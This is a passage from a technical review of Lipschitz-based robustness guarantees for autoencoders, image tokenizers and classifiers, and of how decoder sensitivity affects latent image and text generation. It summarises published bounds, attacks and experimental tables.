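The margin depends on a, b and σ only through the products ab and a‖σ‖, neither of which depends on the units of the code. Reducing a increases the margin if b and σ stay fixed. With b = 5 and the same noise, halving a from 5 to 2.5 doubles the margin to 0.45. But if a fell only because the codes spread out, b rose in proportion and the margin did not improve. If b is unbounded, the formula guarantees no margin, however small a is.

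For an autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly, ab is at least 1, so the Markov bound can guarantee at most √(1 − p) × r, which is 5.7 in the example. If the two networks each have a constant of 5, ab is 25 and the guarantee is 25 times smaller than this maximum.

Limiting the decoder's steepness can't stop an attacker who finds a δ that gives x + δ exactly the same code as t. The decoder then receives the same input it would receive for t, so any autoencoder that reconstructs t well will output that same reconstruction for x + δ.

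Such a limit can only increase the length of the δ needed. If the autoencoder reconstructs x and t exactly, their codes are at least ‖x − t‖/a apart, and a perturbation that moves one code onto the other must have length at least ‖x − t‖/(ab). If the two images are 10 apart and a = b = 5, the minimum length is 0.4.

### What Barrett and colleagues measured

To estimate a VAE's actual margin, Barrett and colleagues attacked it. They started from a large radius, ran maximum damage attacks from several random starting points, and sampled reconstructions to measure the share that stayed within r. If any attack reduced this share to p or less, they lowered the radius and tried again. Unlike the guaranteed margins, this estimate depends on the attacks used, and it can be too high because a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025),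 in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, warn that existing attacks on autoencoders can be too weak and so overstate robustness.

With r = 8 and p = 0.5, every estimated margin was larger than the guaranteed one on both handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. Many were much larger, so the guarantees were often loose.

On the digits, Barrett and colleagues found that VAEs with a Lipschitz limit had larger estimated margins on average than an ordinary VAE at every limit they tried, and the margins grew as the limit fell. Changing the amount of noise affected the margins much less. Latent attacks that tried to turn a 7 into a 2 were also less successful against a VAE with a limit of 5 than against an ordinary one, for perturbations of the same length. Allowing longer perturbations made the attacks more successful against both.

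The more robust networks reconstructed less well, which kept the useful limits between about 5 and 10. Their codes also spread out, and Barrett and colleagues warn of a further danger if this leaves the posteriors of different images hardly overlapping. The latent space can then become a look-up table, in which codes between those of known images have no particular meaning.

Barrett and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on a 2017 laptop. The encoder and decoder always had the same Lipschitz limit, so the tests cannot separate their contributions.

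### Encoder noise as a defence

Noise in the latent code can guarantee robustness even if the decoder has no Lipschitz bound. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) introduced the robustness margin that Barrett and colleagues later used, and derived a bound on it for a "worst-case decoder".

Suppose that the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate. For the unchanged image, suppose also that noisy codes decode to within r of the noise-free reconstruction with probability q. The codes that do so form some region of the latent space, perhaps a very irregular one. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy codes by at most b‖δ‖. Shifting a Gaussian cloud by a distance h can lower a region's probability from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − h/s) but no further, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. This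 stays above one half as long as h is less than sΦ⁻¹(q), so the margin is at least

sΦ⁻¹(q)/b.

The published version uses the smallest noise level and replaces b with the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian at x, so it is accurate only for small perturbations. It also assumes that the perturbation changes the code's mean but not its noise. In support, Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 images from each of three datasets and found that most of the damage came through the mean.

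The decoder has some effect on this bound, because a steep decoder makes q smaller, but the encoder noise has a larger effect. With q = 0.99 and b = 5, noise of standard deviation 1 guarantees a margin of 0.47, while noise of standard deviation 0.03 guarantees only 0.014. In the paper's experiments, VAEs with more encoder noise and smaller encoder Jacobians typically had larger margins. The tokenizers of latent diffusion models usually add almost no noise, so they get hardly any protection from this effect.

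### Experiments that change only the encoder

The encoder's contribution is easiest to see when the decoder is fixed. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) froze the decoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE and retrained the encoder by adversarial training. For each training image, they searched for a perturbation of up to 8/255 per colour value that damages the reconstruction, then trained the encoder to give the perturbed image a code that decodes to the original. An extra loss keeps the codes of unperturbed images close to their old values, so that a diffusion model trained on the old codes still works.

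The table shows reconstruction results. PSNR measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better. PhotoGuard adds small perturbations to photographs to stop other people from editing them with AI.

| Measurement | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs: PSNR | 23.68 | 24.46 |
| Ordinary photographs: FID | 8.79 | 7.92 |
| After PhotoGuard: PSNR | 19.67 | 27.23 |
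| After PhotoGuard: FID | 109.5 | 28.5 |

The decoder had the same weights, and therefore the same Lipschitz constant, in both columns, so the whole improvement came from the encoder. Reconstructions of ordinary photographs also improved on these two measures, although a perceptual distance got slightly worse. PhotoGuard was not designed to attack the retrained encoder, and an attack designed for that encoder might do more damage. The new encoder also largely undoes the protection of photographers who rely on such tools.

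In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) did something similar for tokenizers that replace each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Their attack pushes the code as far as possible from its original value before this replacement, and it doesn't require knowing what the tokens will be used for. When they reconstructed attacked images, TiTok's reconstructions were badly distorted, while the subjects remained recognisable in FlexTok's.

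They then used a third tokenizer, UniTok, to classify images. Attacks of 2/255 per colour value cut its average accuracy on three datasets from 84.1% to zero. Retraining only the encoder raised accuracy under attack to 65.1% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 77.8%. This test did not involve a decoder, so it shows how fragile the encoder was but not how much the encoder and decoder each contribute to the vulnerability.

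For tokenizers of this kind, the Lipschitz argument doesn't apply to the complete autoencoder. When a code crosses the boundary between two codebook entries, the decoder's input jumps from one entry to the other, even if the image barely changes. The map from image to reconstruction is therefore discontinuous and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Researchers disagree about whether the encoder is the weakest part of a latent diffusion model. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports that direct changes to the code hardly fooled the denoiser, the network that generates codes, even when the changes were allowed to be nearly ten times as large as is usual for images. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) likewise finds attacks much less effective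 when they cannot exploit the VAE encoder. But in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), attacks on the denoising process did more damage than attacks on other parts.

None of these experiments varied the decoder's Lipschitz constant while holding the encoder fixed. A simple test would be to freeze one encoder, train several decoders for it under different Lipschitz limits, and attack them all. If the encoder lets an attacker move one image's code onto another's, a decoder with a smaller Lipschitz constant should help only to the extent that it reconstructs the images less faithfully.

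An attack that moves the code as far as possible can also miss the input changes that most affect the reconstruction. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) proves that the perturbation that moves the code furthest follows the leading eigenvector of the encoder's pullback metric. Suppose the encoder stretches one input direction by 10 and another by 1, and the decoder then multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 5. A unit step in the first direction moves the code by 10 but the reconstruction by only 1, while a unit step in the second moves the code by 1 and the reconstruction by 5. The product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants is 50, ten times the Lipschitz constant of the full map from input to reconstruction.

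### Certified training without a Lipschitz limit

Xu and colleagues' method, CIVET, trains a VAE to have a small worst-case error near each training image. It does not explicitly limit the Lipschitz constant of the encoder or the decoder.

1. The method takes the box of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a set amount. Interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer, gives a range for each mean and standard deviation that the encoder could output for an image in this box.
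2. It then finds a box of codes that contains at least a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%, for every mean and standard deviation in those ranges.
3. Interval arithmetic through the decoder bounds the largest reconstruction error for any code in that second box. Training lowers this bound.

For all 32 coordinates of a code to fall inside the box 95% of the time, each must do so 99.84% of the time, so the box must extend about three standard deviations beyond the range of the means. Training on a single large box would be too pessimistic, so Xu and colleagues average the bounds for three boxes that hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability.

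They compared CIVET with Barrett and colleagues' method, which they adapted to a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the mean squared error of the Lipschitz VAE, followed by that of CIVET.

| Dataset and largest change per value | No attack | Certified worst case | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.0049 / 0.0038 | 0.0253 / 0.0230 | 0.0168 / 0.0114 | 0.0211 / 0.0197 |
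| Digits, 0.3 | 0.0064 / 0.0043 | 0.0486 / 0.0507 | 0.0366 / 0.0412 | 0.0409 / 0.0359 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083 / 0.0049 | 0.0105 / 0.0055 | 0.0089 / 0.0053 | 0.0096 / 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112 / 0.0062 | 0.0267 / 0.0153 | 0.0178 / 0.0087 | 0.0252 / 0.0124 |

CIVET did better in all but two tests, both with the largest perturbations of digits. The certified results may favor CIVET, because Xu and colleagues computed the certificates with the same interval arithmetic that CIVET uses in training. The attacks do not have this bias, and CIVET had the lower error in seven of the eight comparisons under attack. Some of its lead, especially on CIFAR-10, comes from better reconstruction before any attack.

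The perturbations in this table are much larger than the ones Barrett and colleagues' formula covers. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 2.8, over ten times the margin of 0.22. A guarantee that only has to hold near real images can evidently cover larger perturbations than one that has to hold everywhere.

CIVET takes longer to train. On CIFAR-10 it took 296 minutes, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz VAE and 45 for an ordinary VAE. A version of CIVET with one box instead of three took 86 minutes and still had lower error than the Lipschitz VAE, both without an attack and in the certified worst case. An engineer can choose the Lipschitz VAE's margin before training, and it holds for every image, whereas CIVET's guarantee requires a new verification run for each image.

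On FIRE, the radio system, training with CIVET instead of ordinary training raised the guaranteed signal-to-noise ratio from −2.35 to 13.88 decibels when the attacker could change the signal by up to 25%. It also lowered the ratio without an attack from 17.79 to 15.82 decibels.

Xu and colleagues did not report Lipschitz constants, so CIVET may well produce networks whose outputs change slowly near the data but sharply elsewhere. The comparison does establish that a VAE can be certified without a strict global Lipschitz limit, and that imposing one is often not the best way to get a certified VAE.

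### A limit on every classifier

In a classifier, by contrast, a known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to certify a prediction in a single forward pass, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains. If the highest class score leads the next by m, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant K, no change to the image smaller than m/(√2 K) can alter the label. Fawzi and colleagues asked how large this safe distance could be for a classifier of any design.

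They assume that a generator with Lipschitz constant L turns standard Gaussian codes into images. Any rule at all may sort these images into classes, as long as no class contains more than half of them. For each image, consider the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. The theorem is that this distance is at most η for a share of the images no smaller than

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

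A change of length η = 2L is enough to alter the label of 83% of the images.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also explains why a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant produces implausible outputs between separate groups. If two classes, A and B, are equally likely, the codes of class A that are more than 2 away from every code of class B have a total probability of at most 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%, and the same is true with the classes exchanged. At least 95.4% of codes are therefore within 2 of a code of the opposite class, and the generator maps such a pair to images at most 2L apart. The 83% figure comes from a simplified formula. The full theorem gives at least 95.4% for two equal classes and 99.5% for ten, since more classes mean more boundaries.

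Whether 2L is a small change depends on the norm of the images. We can choose units in which the average image has the same norm as the average code, about √d for a code with d coordinates.

| Latent coordinates | Typical length | 2L when L = 1 | 2L when L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20% of it | 100% of it |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2% of it | 10% of it |

The length of a typical code grows with the number of coordinates, but the distance to the nearest class boundary does not. The theorem rules out almost nothing with 100 coordinates and L = 5, but with 10,000 coordinates and L = 1 it implies that no classifier can withstand changes of 2% on most images. A smaller L makes the limit stricter, so a smoother generator is a disadvantage here.

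The proportion of vulnerable images equals the bound when the generator stretches all distances by exactly L and a flat boundary through the origin separates the codes of two classes. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the most robust classifiers have flat boundaries in latent space, although these boundaries may be strongly curved in image space. A classifier that divides the latent space like a chessboard can be far more vulnerable, because almost every code is near a boundary.

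### Perturbations that fool two classifiers at once

The same argument covers attacks that transfer from one classifier to another. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share e of the generated images and no class holds more than a share ½ − e. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a share of images of at least

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)) − 2e,

a single perturbation of length η or less changes both labels. (The e in the exponential is the usual constant, 2.718.) If the classifiers disagree on 2% of images, a perturbation of length 2L fools both on at least 79% of them. An attacker could in principle prepare the perturbation without knowing which of the two classifiers is in use.

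All these perturbations turn one generated image into another. Ordinary attacks can leave the set of generated images, and they often succeed with much smaller changes. Fawzi and colleagues show how to remove most of this extra vulnerability from any classifier. Their method replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then classifies that image.

To change the new classifier's label for a generated image x, an attacker must move x at least half the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. Suppose the attacker moves x by a distance h and the label changes. The generated image nearest to the new point is at most h away from that point, because x is itself a generated image at that distance. This nearest image is therefore at most 2h from x. Since it has a different label from x, 2h must be at least the distance from x to the nearest generated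 image of another class.

This defence requires a search through the latent space for every input, and it helps only if the generator produces the real data accurately.

### How far real classifiers are from the limit

In 2018 Fawzi and colleagues trained one GAN on photographs of house numbers and another on CIFAR-10, each with 100 latent coordinates. They estimated each generator's steepness from 100 codes and compared the resulting limits on robustness with the robustness of actual classifiers. The table shows how large a change is needed to alter the label for a quarter of the images, as a share of the average length of an image vector. The classifiers are a ResNet-101 for the house numbers and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10.

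| Kind of change | House numbers: limit | House numbers: measured | CIFAR-10: limit | CIFAR-10: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the code | 1.6% | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.36% |
| From one generated image to another | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 0.83% |
| Any change to the image | 36% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.20% |

The classifiers' robustness to changes in latent space was within a factor of about two to four of the limit. For arbitrary changes to the image, their robustness fell short of the limit by a factor of about 26 on house numbers and 50 on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, the Wide ResNet fell short by a factor of 500. The smoothness of the data therefore cannot be the main reason these classifiers were fragile.

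*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion using data samples instead of a generator, and argues that impossibility theorems should not discourage the search for more robust classifiers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that such limits ignore the true labels, so they may misrepresent what a useful classifier could achieve. For example, a flat boundary through the middle of the Gaussian cloud is the most robust way to divide it, but may not separate cats from dogs.

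### Whether natural images fit the theorem

Fawzi and colleagues doubt that natural images satisfy their assumption. Their theorem covers every classifier, including a human viewer. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent coordinates, tiny changes to most images would make people see a different object. If human vision is more robust than this, no such generator describes natural images. A generator with 100 coordinates would not contradict robust human vision, because the theorem's limits on robustness are still large in that case.

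The more likely explanation is that the map from Gaussian noise to images has to be steep between different kinds of object. A change of 2% could also, in principle, be obvious, because the theorem bounds the length of a change and not how visible it is.

The earlier mixture of two unit Gaussians centred at −5 and 5, with the decoder D(z) = z, shows how much the assumption matters. A classifier with its boundary at zero withstands any change of size up to 2 on 99.9% of the data. With a single unit Gaussian and the same decoder, no classifier with two equally likely classes could do so on more than 4.6%.

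The theorem similarly does not cover generators that receive a class label along with the code, since they can use a separate function for each class. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the analysis to such generators. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies the robustness of classifiers whose codes roughly follow a Gaussian mixture. It calculates how far a code can move before the label changes and divides that distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, so this guarantee also depends on a smooth encoder.

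### Stable reconstructions and fragile labels

The guarantees for autoencoders and the limits for classifiers follow from the same Lipschitz condition, but they concern different outputs. A reconstruction can change slightly without harm, whereas a label is discrete, and close to a class boundary a very small change is enough to switch it.

Both results can hold for the same system. Suppose a noise-free autoencoder has 10,000 latent coordinates and reconstructs every generated image exactly, and its encoder and decoder each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Images have a typical length of 100. An attacker replaces x with another generated image that is 2 away and belongs to a different class. The autoencoder reproduces the new image, so its output also moves by 2, or 2% of the typical length, which is as stable as an exact autoencoder can be. A classifier that receives the reconstruction will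 still change its label, and by the theorem most images have such a neighbour.

Passing inputs through a smooth autoencoder before classifying them can therefore remove changes that move an input away from the images the decoder can generate, as the nearest-image classifier does. A change that turns one such image into another will remain, because an accurate autoencoder reproduces the changed image.

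## Does decoder sensitivity explain failures in latent image and text generation?

The second model in a two-stage generator never reproduces the encoder's codes exactly, so the decoder must decode inputs it did not see in training. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a decoder's sensitivity to errors in the codes affects the quality of generated images and text. But these experiments measure average behaviour, not Lipschitz constants, and most change the codes along with the decoder.

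### How errors reach the decoder

An autoregressive image generator produces a sequence of tokens, each standing for one entry in a codebook, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It is trained with the true earlier tokens as context but generates from its own predictions, so one wrong token alters the context for all later ones and errors accumulate. A diffusion model instead leaves some error throughout the latent code, because it removes noise with an imperfect network in a limited number of steps.

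The decoder is already frozen when the second model trains, so it cannot adapt to either kind of error. With an inequality from optimal transport, one can use a Lipschitz bound on the decoder to bound the resulting error in the output, but only if one knows how far the generated codes are from the real ones.

### Perturbed FID

In *Robust Latent Matters*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) imitate an autoregressive model's mistakes without training one. They encode images, pick a share of each image's tokens at random, and replace each chosen token with a random one of its nearest codebook entries. They decode the altered tokens and compute the FID, a score of how far a set of images is from real ones (lower is better). Perturbed FID is the average FID over 15 settings, which replace between 50% and 90% of the tokens and draw the replacements from the nearest 200, 280 or 360 entries. They scale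 these neighbor counts with the size of the codebook.

To test the measure, they trained the same generator, LlamaGen-B, on tokens from each of 11 tokenizers. The last column shows results with guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the class label's influence.

| Tokenizer | Codebook entries | FID of reconstructions | Perturbed FID | FID of generated images | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
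| VQGAN | 16,384 | 4.50 | 18.18 | 37.39 | 14.80 |
| LlamaGen | 16,384 | 2.19 | 13.12 | 26.34 | 8.61 |
| IBQ | 16,384 | 1.41 | 16.35 | 30.19 | 11.01 |
| VQGAN-LC | 16,384 | 3.27 | 16.78 | 31.35 | 11.80 |
| IBQ | 8,192 | 1.87 | 19.62 | 30.91 | 10.85 |
| TiTok | 8,192 | 1.03 | 3.55 | 25.66 | 8.84 |
| XQGAN | 8,192 | 0.81 | 7.91 | 25.43 | 10.18 |
| XQGAN | 4,096 | 0.91 | 6.98 | 13.58 | 6.91 |
| RobustTok | 4,096 | 1.02 | 2.28 | 9.47 | 5.67 |
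| MaskGIT | 1,024 | 2.28 | 4.20 | 18.02 | 5.85 |
| IBQ | 1,024 | 2.24 | 6.37 | 35.33 | 11.01 |

Qiu and colleagues trained their tokenizer, RobustTok, on perturbed tokens. It reconstructs slightly worse than XQGAN with the same codebook size (1.02 against 0.91) but generates considerably better (9.47 against 13.58).

Perturbed FID predicts generation quality best among tokenizers with the same codebook size. The table contains 11 pairs of such tokenizers. Without guidance, the tokenizer with the lower perturbed FID generates better images in 10 pairs, while the one with the better reconstructions does so in 8. With guidance, the counts are 11 and 7. The one exception for perturbed FID is TiTok against XQGAN at 8,192 entries, where perturbed FID differs by more than a factor of two but the generated images are about equally good.

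The relationship is much weaker across codebook sizes. IBQ with 1,024 entries has half the perturbed FID of the LlamaGen tokenizer but generates worse images. Over all 11 tokenizers, the rank correlation with generation quality without guidance is about 0.68 for perturbed FID and 0.71 for ordinary reconstruction FID. With guidance, perturbed FID correlates more strongly, at 0.72 compared with 0.53 for reconstruction FID.

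Qiu and colleagues' perturbed FID is not a Lipschitz constant, although they motivate it by the ratio of output change to latent error, which they call Lipschitz smoothness. Doubling every codebook vector and having the decoder halve its input leaves each entry's neighbours unchanged, so perturbed FID stays the same while the Lipschitz constant halves. A tokenizer can also get a low perturbed FID because neighbouring codebook entries represent similar image content, however steep its decoder is. And because FID compares sets of images rather than pairs, a decoder that turned each perturbed code into a realistic photograph of something else would also score well.

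### What else changed in RobustTok

Training on perturbed tokens changes the encoder and the codebook as well as the decoder. Qiu and colleagues found that RobustTok uses some codebook entries far more often than others, whereas a tokenizer trained without perturbation uses them more evenly. A more uneven token distribution may be easier for the second model to learn.

Their tests with a larger generator suggest that such effects matter. Halving XQGAN's codebook from 8,192 to 4,096 entries lowered perturbed FID only from 7.91 to 6.98, but nearly halved the FID of generated images, from 14.64 to 7.91. Perturbing the tokens of a tenth of the training images then lowered perturbed FID to 3.61 and generation FID to 4.60. Perturbing half of the images instead gave a perturbed FID of 4.52, still better than without perturbation, but worsened generation FID to 9.31. Reconstruction FID had risen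 to 3.97, so the decoder had lost too much detail for its robustness to improve generation.

### Over-compact codes and the Variance Expansion loss

Tokenizers with continuous codes can fail in a related way. Li and colleagues trained two autoencoders on a branching pattern in the plane, then trained a diffusion model on each set of codes. One autoencoder reconstructed better, and its diffusion model reached a lower training loss but generated clearly worse samples. That autoencoder's codes had collapsed into a needle-like shape, so even small sampling errors moved codes off the shape and into regions that the decoder mapped to invalid points.

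The collapse follows from the hidden Jacobian penalty σ²T, where σ is the standard deviation of the latent noise and T is the squared Frobenius norm of the decoder's Jacobian. With a tiny KL weight, training avoids this penalty by removing almost all the noise. With so little noise, nothing penalises the encoder for placing the codes of different images very close together.

The Variance Expansion loss replaces the KL term with λ/σ², plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The noise settles where the two gradients cancel:

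2σT = 2λ/σ³, so σ⁴ = λ/T.

If the decoder is four times as steep in one place as in another, T is 16 times as large and the noise is half as large. Li and colleagues also considered rewarding the variance directly with −λσ². This fails because both gradients are then proportional to σ, so they do not balance at a particular noise level. A logarithmic reward gives σ² = λ/T, but they preferred the inverse form because it resists collapse more strongly when σ is small.

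Substituting the balanced σ back into the loss shows how much this method discourages steepness. The two terms become equal and add up to

2√(λT) = 2√λ ‖J‖_F.

The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the Frobenius norm. Unlike the logarithmic penalty in an ordinary VAE, it discourages further increases just as strongly when the decoder is already steep.

Spreading out the codes would easily reduce this penalty, since multiplying the codes and their noise by ten cuts λ/σ² a hundredfold. Li and colleagues therefore add a term that grows exponentially with code size, although they give it a weight of only 10⁻⁶.

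The loss improved generation in every pairing they tested. With VA-VAE, a tokenizer whose codes are trained to resemble the features of a pretrained vision network, FID fell from 19.85 to 15.50, but reconstruction FID rose from 0.35 to 0.45. With a standard tokenizer, FID fell from 22.25 to 19.70. Their best system reached an FID of 1.18 with guidance, compared with 1.35 for an earlier VA-VAE system, but they also changed the optimiser for that run.

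A sweep of KL weights makes the explanation less certain. Each row of the table is a tokenizer with its own diffusion model.

| Loss on the code | Noise variance σ² | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, weight 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.39 | 23.12 |
| KL, weight 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 22.87 |
| KL, weight 1 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 23.18 |
| KL, weight 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 23.31 |
| KL, weight 8 | 0.94 | 2.36 | 27.54 |
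| Variance Expansion | 0.06 | 0.46 | 18.90 |

From the first row to the fourth, the noise variance rises about 19 million-fold, but generation quality hardly changes. Worse reconstruction may have cancelled the benefit of more noise. But the Variance Expansion tokenizer has about as much noise as the one with a KL weight of 1 and generates far better images, so the amount of noise cannot fully explain generation quality.

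Li and colleagues attribute their results to noise that adapts to the decoder's local sensitivity. Kumar and Poole's formula shows that a VAE's noise also adapts, though differently. The two kinds of code may also differ in how easily a diffusion model learns them, because the KL term pulls the means of the codes toward zero, while the Variance Expansion loss largely leaves them free. Measuring each decoder's Jacobian relative to the spread of its codes would help separate these explanations.

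### Training the decoder on noisy codes

A more direct remedy is to show the decoder damaged codes during training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, replace each code z with

(1 − τ)z + 3τε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The decoder must still reconstruct the clean image. At τ = 0.5 it receives half the code plus noise of standard deviation 1.5, which is far more damage than a VAE's noise usually does. During generation the noise is off.

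Compared with an identical tokenizer trained without noise, this lowered FID from 6.97 to 5.56 for SiT-B, a flow-matching generator, and from 3.31 to 2.77 for MAR-B, an autoregressive one. Also hiding random image patches from the encoder lowered the scores to 5.50 and 2.65. Adding noise without shrinking the code helped MAR-B but not SiT-B. Yang and colleagues suspect that the original signal stays dominant in that case. An encoder can keep the signal dominant by enlarging its codes, since the small KL weight hardly penalises their size.

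Training on noise need not lower the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that two equally likely images have the values −1 and 1, that their codes are also −1 and 1, and that training adds noise of standard deviation 0.5 to the codes. The decoder with the smallest squared error outputs the average of the two images, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy code:

D(z) = tanh(z/0.5²) = tanh(4z).

The noise-trained decoder has slope 4 at z = 0, whereas the straight line D(z) = z has slope 1 everywhere. But if a generated code is 0.9 instead of 1, the noise-trained decoder's output changes by 0.0008 and the straight line's by 0.1. The noise-trained decoder is flat near the two codes and steep between them, where few generated codes should fall. It is therefore much more robust to typical errors, even though its Lipschitz constant is four times as large.

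Yang and colleagues also compared several tokenizers, each with several generators. The Stable Diffusion 3 tokenizer had the best reconstruction FID (0.21, against 0.68 for the denoising tokenizer), but its generation FID with SiT was worse than the denoising tokenizer's (9.57 against 5.13). VA-VAE did better than the denoising tokenizer with SiT (4.33 against 5.13) but far worse with MAR (16.66 against 2.43). VA-VAE had the same decoder, with the same Lipschitz constant, in both cases, so the difference must come from the codes that the two generators produced. Therefore, no property of the decoder alone can predict how well a tokenizer will work.

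Representation autoencoders, as Li and colleagues describe them, use a fixed, pretrained vision network as the encoder and add Gaussian noise to its codes. Since the encoder does not change, the noise can affect only the decoder. Li and colleagues object that a single noise level ignores differences in sensitivity between parts of the latent space.

### The same trade-off in text

In *DiLaDiff*, Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between reconstruction and generation for text. Their encoder compresses features from BERT, a pretrained language model, into a code that helps a decoder fill in masked tokens. During training, they add noise to the features or mask them, and also mask parts of the code.

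| Damage during training | Tokens recovered from real texts | Perplexity of generated texts | Mauve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 69.4% | 62.9 | 82 |
| Weak | 81.1% | 98.5 | 24 |

Strong damage made the autoencoder less accurate but the generator much better.

The failure arises when the decoder is given generated codes rather than the encoder's own. Training the autoencoder with an intermediate amount of damage instead of strong damage gave slightly better texts from the encoder's own codes (Mauve scores of 90 and 87, respectively) but clearly worse texts from generated codes (73 and 82).

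This gap could arise because the decoder is more sensitive to errors of a given size, or because the codes are harder to learn and the second model makes larger errors. Lemercier and colleagues favour the second explanation, since encoders trained only to reconstruct push codes apart and leave a sparse latent space. *Generative modelling in latent space* uses the term modelability for how easily a generative model can capture the distribution of the codes. Modelability often improves together with robustness, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

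### Sensitive and insensitive directions

Jeong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that decoder sensitivity itself matters, because one of their experiments leaves the codes, the diffusion model and the decoder unchanged. They studied the VA-VAE decoder in blocks of 128 code coordinates. Its largest squared sensitivity is 408 times its smallest, and an error in the most sensitive direction moves the image about 4.3 times as far as a typical error in a random direction.

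They then added noise to the codes of 256 real images and had a trained diffusion model predict each clean code in one step. Since they knew the true codes, they could remove part of the prediction error along chosen directions. They did this once along the 16 most sensitive directions of every block and once along the 16 least sensitive, removing the same amount of squared latent error each time.

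| Stage of generation (0 = noise, 1 = clean) | Latent error removed | Image error after correcting sensitive directions | Image error after correcting insensitive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 34% lower | 0.8% higher |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 19% lower | 0.3% lower |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 7% lower | 0.6% lower |

A small part of the latent error therefore causes a large part of the image error. This effect shrinks toward the end of generation, and it was measured on one-step predictions, not finished samples. Image error here means squared pixel error, which can differ from what a viewer notices.

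RB-LDC, the method Jeong and colleagues propose, protects the sensitive directions. It first whitens the code, which gives every direction a variance of 1, and then multiplies direction i by √λᵢ. If noise of variance v is then added, undoing the scaling divides that variance by λᵢ. The noise in direction i therefore causes a squared image error of about hᵢv/λᵢ, where hᵢ is the decoder's squared sensitivity in that direction. For a fixed total of the λᵢ, the sum of these errors is smallest when λᵢ is proportional to √hᵢ.

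If two directions have squared sensitivities of 16 and 1, and their λ values must sum to 2, equal scaling gives an error of 17v. The best choice is λ = 1.6 and 0.4, which gives 10v + 2.5v = 12.5v. It also lowers the decoder's steepness in the new coordinates from 4 to √10 ≈ 3.2 without increasing the total variance of the code. The full method averages over all the noise levels in a diffusion schedule and also covers noise too strong for this approximation. The scaling is invertible, so reconstructions from clean codes stay the same.

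Jeong and colleagues tested the recoding by adding Gaussian noise to the codes at 15 levels, recovering the codes with the best linear estimate and decoding them. For VA-VAE in blocks of 128, the recoding lowered FID by 17.1 on average compared with whitening alone. It also helped on average in the other four configurations, which included Stable Diffusion's tokenizer. However, FID rose by up to 33 at three intermediate noise levels. When they assigned the same scaling factors to directions at random, the average result was slightly worse than with no scaling, so the gain depends on protecting the right directions.

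But when they trained diffusion models from scratch on the codes, the recoding made generated images worse.

| Codes used to train the diffusion model | FID after 400,000 updates |
|---|---|
| Original VA-VAE codes | 3.87 |
| Whitened codes | 6.45 |
| Whitened and recoded | 9.01 |

Whitening and recoding did about equal harm. The recoding in this test used sensitivities measured in the features of a random convolutional network instead of in pixels. A milder recoding, which limited the largest λᵢ to four times the smallest, scored between 11.8 and 12.3 after 150,000 updates. This was about the same as whitening alone (12.3) and worse than the original codes (9.1).

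The theory behind RB-LDC assumes a fixed amount of noise and does not cover how well a network learns the new codes. The training results suggest that the diffusion model made larger or more harmful errors on these codes. Making a decoder less sensitive to a given error therefore does not ensure better images if it also makes the codes harder to generate.

### Margins between tokens

A text decoder's robustness depends only partly on its slope. The decoder computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest score, so an error in the code changes the text only if it gives a different token the highest score.

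Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, adapt the guarantee for classifiers to this case. Let m be the margin, the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose that within distance R of the code, the difference between the winning score and any other score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The token then survives every error shorter than

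min(R, m/L).

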